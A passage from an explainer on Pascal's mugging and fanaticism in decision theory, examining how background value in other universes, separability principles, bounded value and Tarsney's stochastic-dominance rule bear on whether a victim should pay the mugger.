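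The case for paying works only if the speech is at least slightly better evidence for a reward for paying than for a reward for refusing, and if her credence falls more slowly than the number rises. The many-muggers reply works only if the speech is equally good evidence for both rewards, or better evidence for a reward for refusing. Hiller and Hasan give a plausible reason to think that a man who asks for a wallet has no magical powers, but much less reason to think that a being who had them would be as likely to reward a refusal as to keep his word.

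## Should the value in other universes affect the choice?

If the victim gives the mugger's universe some credence, she should also consider universes that have nothing to do with him. Anyone living in them has a good or bad life whether or not she pays him. Philosophers use the term "background value" for value that exists regardless of the agent's choice. On some of the theories that let her refuse the mugger, her decision depends on how much background value there is, or on how unsure she is about it, even though she cannot change it.

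### How a limit makes other universes matter

The earlier formula for a limit on value, B × n/(n + B), counted only the lives at stake. Suppose it applies to every life in existence. Let B be 10^12 as before, and let n be the number of lives that exist whatever the victim does. The mugger asks for enough money to save one life elsewhere, about $2,000 in Wilkinson's malaria example.

Saving that one life would raise total value by about B²/(n + B)². A huge promise, if the mugger kept it, would bring total value almost to its limit, a rise of about B²/(n + B). If her credence in the promise is p, a large enough promise is worth paying for only if

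p × B²/(n + B) > B²/(n + B)²

which simplifies to

p > 1/(n + B)

The mugger's best possible offer is worth p × (n + B) lives. The table shows the result for a credence of 10^-16.

| Lives that exist anyway | Value of his best offer, in lives | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.0001 | Refuse |
| 10^10 (roughly our own world) | about 0.0001 | Refuse |
| 10^16 | about 1 | Either |
| 10^18 | about 100 | Pay |

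The extra lives favour paying because they reduce the value of the life the victim gives up. With 10^18 people already in existence, saving one more adds only a trillionth of the value it would add in an empty world, while the room left below the limit shrinks to a millionth. The mugger's offer therefore becomes a million times more attractive relative to the life she gives up, and a promise of slightly more than 10^16 lives is enough. So if a cosmologist convinced her that 10^18 people live in universes she can never reach, she would have to hand over money that she would otherwise have kept.

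In practice she doesn't know n. Suppose she thinks it is either 0 or 10^18, and that the mugger's honesty doesn't depend on which. A life matters a trillion times more if n is 0, so that possibility dominates her calculation. She should refuse unless her credence that n is 0 is below about 1 in 10 billion. This usually saves her money, but her decision again depends on a tiny credence.

The mugger's honesty probably isn't independent of n, because his own universe exists if he is telling the truth. Suppose his universe already holds 10^18 people if he is honest, and nobody exists beyond our world if he is lying. His promise would then add value only where value is already close to its limit, and the value of his best offer would fall from 10^-4 of a life to 10^-10 of a life. A larger population in his universe would reduce it further.

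### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Many philosophers think that no such discovery about other universes should change what the victim ought to do. They accept some form of separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect.

The best-known use of the principle comes from population ethics. On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A couple deciding whether to have a child would then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A child with a welfare of 50 raises the average if everyone else averages 40, but lowers it if they average 60. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit considered this absurd, and their argument became known as the Egyptology objection. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson raises a similar objection against people who reject fanaticism.

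Beckstead and Thomas use a distant galaxy instead of Egypt in their argument, and Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) sets it out in detail. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse one of the trades in the devil's chain, where the prize grows enormously and its probability falls slightly. Suppose a woman refuses to give up a 0.501 chance of 1,000 happy lives for a 0.5 chance of any larger number. The argument then turns to two other options and a galaxy that neither of them affects.

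| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | a googolplex lives | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | a googolplex + 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 0 |

X is obviously better than Y, since it offers a much higher chance of many more lives. But once she counts people in a galaxy she cannot reach, Y gives a 0.501 chance of 1,000 lives and X gives a 0.5 chance of a larger number. She refuses to accept a slightly lower chance in exchange for more lives, so she must then deny that X is better.

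The example relies on a coincidence, because the galaxy has inhabitants exactly when X succeeds. Wilkinson's earlier defence of fanaticism has a version without this coincidence. He imagines an agent who is very unsure how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If she is unsure enough, she is more likely to reach any given level of total value by taking a long shot at an enormous good than by taking a safe option, so she should take the long shot. But suppose she rejects fanaticism and also thinks that a known amount of past happiness makes no difference to her choice. Then, whatever archaeologists found, she would conclude that the long shot was no better than the safe option. She must therefore judge the long shot better until she does the research, even though she already knows that the research would change her mind.

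### How separability turns against fanaticism

Russell agrees that these arguments look strong. His reply is that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself.

In its general form, separability is the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better, even if the background is uncertain. To show the problem with this, Russell adapts a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, which Zachary Goodsell had applied to populations. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The number of lives it creates is w. The results of lotteries X and Y depend on w and one extra coin flip.

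| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| W here and W in a distant galaxy | 2w | 2w |
| X here and Y in a distant galaxy | 2w | 2w |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. W creates one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X. For the same reason, W is better than Y. By separability, W here and W in the distant galaxy must therefore be better than X here and Y there. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so neither combination can be better than the other.

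So if only the total number of happy lives matters, nobody can accept separability in full, whether or not they are fanatics. One way to keep separability is to deny that lives count the same wherever they are. Russell describes a theory that sets separate limits on nearby value and distant value, then adds the two. On this theory, lives in a distant galaxy never affect a choice between two nearby options, and fanaticism is false because the total has a limit. Russell also proves, more generally, that full separability and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, given a few modest assumptions about outcomes.

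Separate limits would also reverse the effect of other universes on the mugging. If 10^18 people already live far away, distant value is close to its limit and the mugger can add little to it, while a life saved nearby keeps its full value. With each limit at 10^12, his best offer is worth about 10^-10 of a life, and the victim should refuse. But separate limits have a strange implication: once a distant place is near its limit, adding more happy people there adds almost no value, however many are added. The theory must also limit the number of such places, since a mugger who could keep adding universes, each with its own limit, could make the total as large as he liked.

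The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It relies on the assumption that if, whatever you learned, one option would be no better than another, then it is no better now. But under fanaticism, some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, are better than any prize they can give. Suppose two such gambles are decided by separate coins, and one has slightly better prizes. That gamble is better before either is played. But once it is played, whatever prize it gives will be worth less than the other gamble, which is still unplayed. So a fanatic has to reject the assumption that this argument for fanaticism relies on.

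### Restricted versions of the principle

A defender of fanaticism can make separability consistent with her view by restricting it to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The distant-galaxy argument needs only this restricted version. Russell doubts that there is a good reason for the restriction. If distant lives are irrelevant because the choice doesn't affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes are possible. Wilkinson agrees that the restricted version is too weak, because it would still allow a present-day choice to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

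He proposes instead to apply separability only when the background is probabilistically independent of both options, so that learning how the background turned out would not change the probabilities of either option's outcomes. In Russell's lotteries, the same coins decide what happens here and in the distant galaxy, so the restricted principle does not apply and the contradiction disappears. An argument like the one about the Indus Valley still works, and together with stochastic dominance it leads to fanaticism.

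Wilkinson also gives a reason for the restriction. When the background is independent, each possible amount of background value leaves the agent with the same two options, with a constant added to every outcome. She faces the same comparison each time, so her answer should stay the same. This is a better defence than that the restricted principle avoids the contradiction. But Wilkinson acknowledges that the principle supports far more than fanaticism, because with stochastic dominance it implies nearly every verdict of expected value theory. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save 1,000 people for certain rather than take a slightly better-than-even chance of saving 2,000 has a reason to doubt the principle.

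Someone who puts a limit on value can avoid part of the Egyptology objection by choosing a different formula for value. In one of Russell's models, n happy lives have a value of −2^-n, so each extra life halves the remaining distance to a limit of 0. If another k lives exist elsewhere, every value is multiplied by 2^-k, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. A mugging victim who used this formula, stretched so that a single life made less difference, could ignore any known number of people in other universes.

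However, the formula has no lower limit. If unhappy lives count as negative numbers, one gives a value of −2, two give −4, and three give −8. A mugger who promises happy lives would then fail, but one who threatens to create miserable people could succeed however low our credence in the threat. The problem extends beyond this formula. Russell shows that if known background value never affects a choice, several further principles of rational choice require a person to be a fanatic about gains, losses, or both.

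He finds that every consistent combination of principles is strange in some way, and he thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them, so he does not conclude whether fanaticism is true or false. The Egyptology objection therefore gives the victim a real reason against a limit on total value, but it does not prove that she should pay.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018, revised 2020), Tarsney lets uncertainty about background value affect what an agent should do, and tries to show that this is an advantage. He replaces expected utility theory with the single requirement that a rational agent must not choose a stochastically dominated option, but may choose any other. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

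Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The first ticket does better if the coin lands heads. But both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first. Almost all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose the first.

The requirement looks much too weak to replace expected utility theory. As Tarsney points out, someone could satisfy it without preferring a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving ten. The second option has a slightly higher chance of saving somebody, so the first doesn't dominate it.

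Things change if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure what that total is. Suppose a woman can save one life for certain or toss a coin and save three if it lands heads. Her probabilities for the background value peak at some central figure and fall by 10% for each life's worth of value above or below it. Now choose any target for the total. The certain life makes the difference only if the background is exactly one life short of the target. The coin toss makes the difference if she wins and the background is one, two or three lives short. If the target is in the lower half of the range and the probability of being one life short is q, the coin toss makes the difference with a probability of:

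1/2 × (q + 0.9q + 0.81q) = 1.355q

This is more than q, so the coin toss gives her a better chance of reaching the target. The toss does even better for targets in the upper half, because some larger shortfalls are then more likely than a shortfall of one. The coin toss therefore dominates the certain life, so she must choose the toss, as she must under expected value theory.

Now replace the coin toss with a 1% chance of saving a googolplex lives. If she wins, she can make up virtually any shortfall. But for a target in the lower half, the probabilities of all the possible shortfalls add up to only 10q:

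0.01 × (q + 0.9q + 0.81q + …) = 0.1q

This is less than q, so the certain life gives her a better chance of reaching a low target, while the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching a very high one. Neither option dominates the other, and she may choose either. With these figures, she is never required to take a gamble with less than a 10% chance of success, however large the prize.

Real uncertainty about the universe is much wider than this. If the victim's probabilities fall by one part in s for each life's worth of value, she may refuse promises with a credence below about 1/s. With s at 10^12, she may refuse a mugger whose promise has a credence of 10^-16, whatever he offers. With s at 10^18, she must give up one life's worth of value for a promise, at that same credence, of slightly more than 10^16 lives. These figures are almost the same as in the earlier case of a limit on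 value, but here they depend on her uncertainty about background value rather than its amount. Learning that another 10^18 people exist would make no difference if it left her as unsure as before about everything else.

Tarsney therefore gives a reason for a probability threshold, such as the earlier figure of about 1 in a billion, that doesn't depend on the mugger. But the threshold may be too low to help someone who takes other universes seriously. *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* explains that Tarsney bases the uncertainty on possibilities such as an unexplored part of the galaxy that contains vast happiness or suffering. Other universes could contain far more of both. The less the victim knows about them, the wider her uncertainty and the lower the threshold, so she can be obliged to pay the mugger because she knows so little about the kind of world he describes.

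This argument works only if background value meets three conditions. First, its extreme values must not be too improbable. Their probabilities may fall by a steady proportion, as in the example, but with a bell curve they fall faster, and the argument recovers far fewer ordinary verdicts. Second, there must be no worst possible total. If there were one, saving a life for certain would guarantee a total above it and the coin toss would not, so the coin toss could not dominate. Third, Tarsney assumes that background value is independent of the payoff, which is false in the mugger's story if his honesty is evidence of a populous universe beyond ours.

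Even where the theory permits the victim to refuse, it also permits paying. Tarsney intends this, because he thinks taking long shots of this kind is optional rather than irrational. Russell calls the theory's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted for the same reason, and notes that it leaves a great many options impossible to compare. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds the theory absurd as a complete replacement for expected value, but keeps stochastic dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. It is useful there because, for example, the slightly better Petrograd game stochastically dominates the St Petersburg game.

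### When the total is already infinite

Background value can also make it impossible to compare the options by expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about the future supports a probability distribution with no expected value, because extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are too likely for the probability-weighted sum to converge. If the victim includes the uncertain value of the future in the total for each option, the expected total is undefined whether she pays or refuses.

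If other universes contain infinitely many happy people and no misery, the total value is already infinite, and adding the 3^^^^3 lives the mugger promises would not increase it. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) examines this problem, which threatens ordinary morality as much as it does the mugger's argument. Saving a drowning child or preventing a war would not increase an infinite total either. If there is also infinite misery, the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

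A limit on value gives the same result. The victim with a credence of 10^-16 refuses to pay if there are no existing lives, but pays if there are 10^18. If the number is infinite, value is already at its limit, so neither the promise nor the payment can change it, and she has no reason to prefer either choice. Under Tarsney's rule, if she is certain that the total is infinite, every option gives the same total, so none dominates and she may choose any of them.

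However, she is unlikely to be certain that the world is infinite. Suppose she is 99% confident that it is, and treats all her options as equal in that case. Her choice then depends on the remaining 1%, the chance that the world is finite. In a finite world, the mugger's promise and the child in the pond both make a difference to the total value. The 1% credence divides the expected value of each by 100, which does not change which is larger.

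She could instead count only the difference her choice makes, as in Colyvan's relative expectation theory, or measure the total in surreal numbers. Either way, saving the child is worth one life even in an infinite world, as it should be. But the mugger's promise is then worth 3^^^^3 lives multiplied by her credence that he will keep it.
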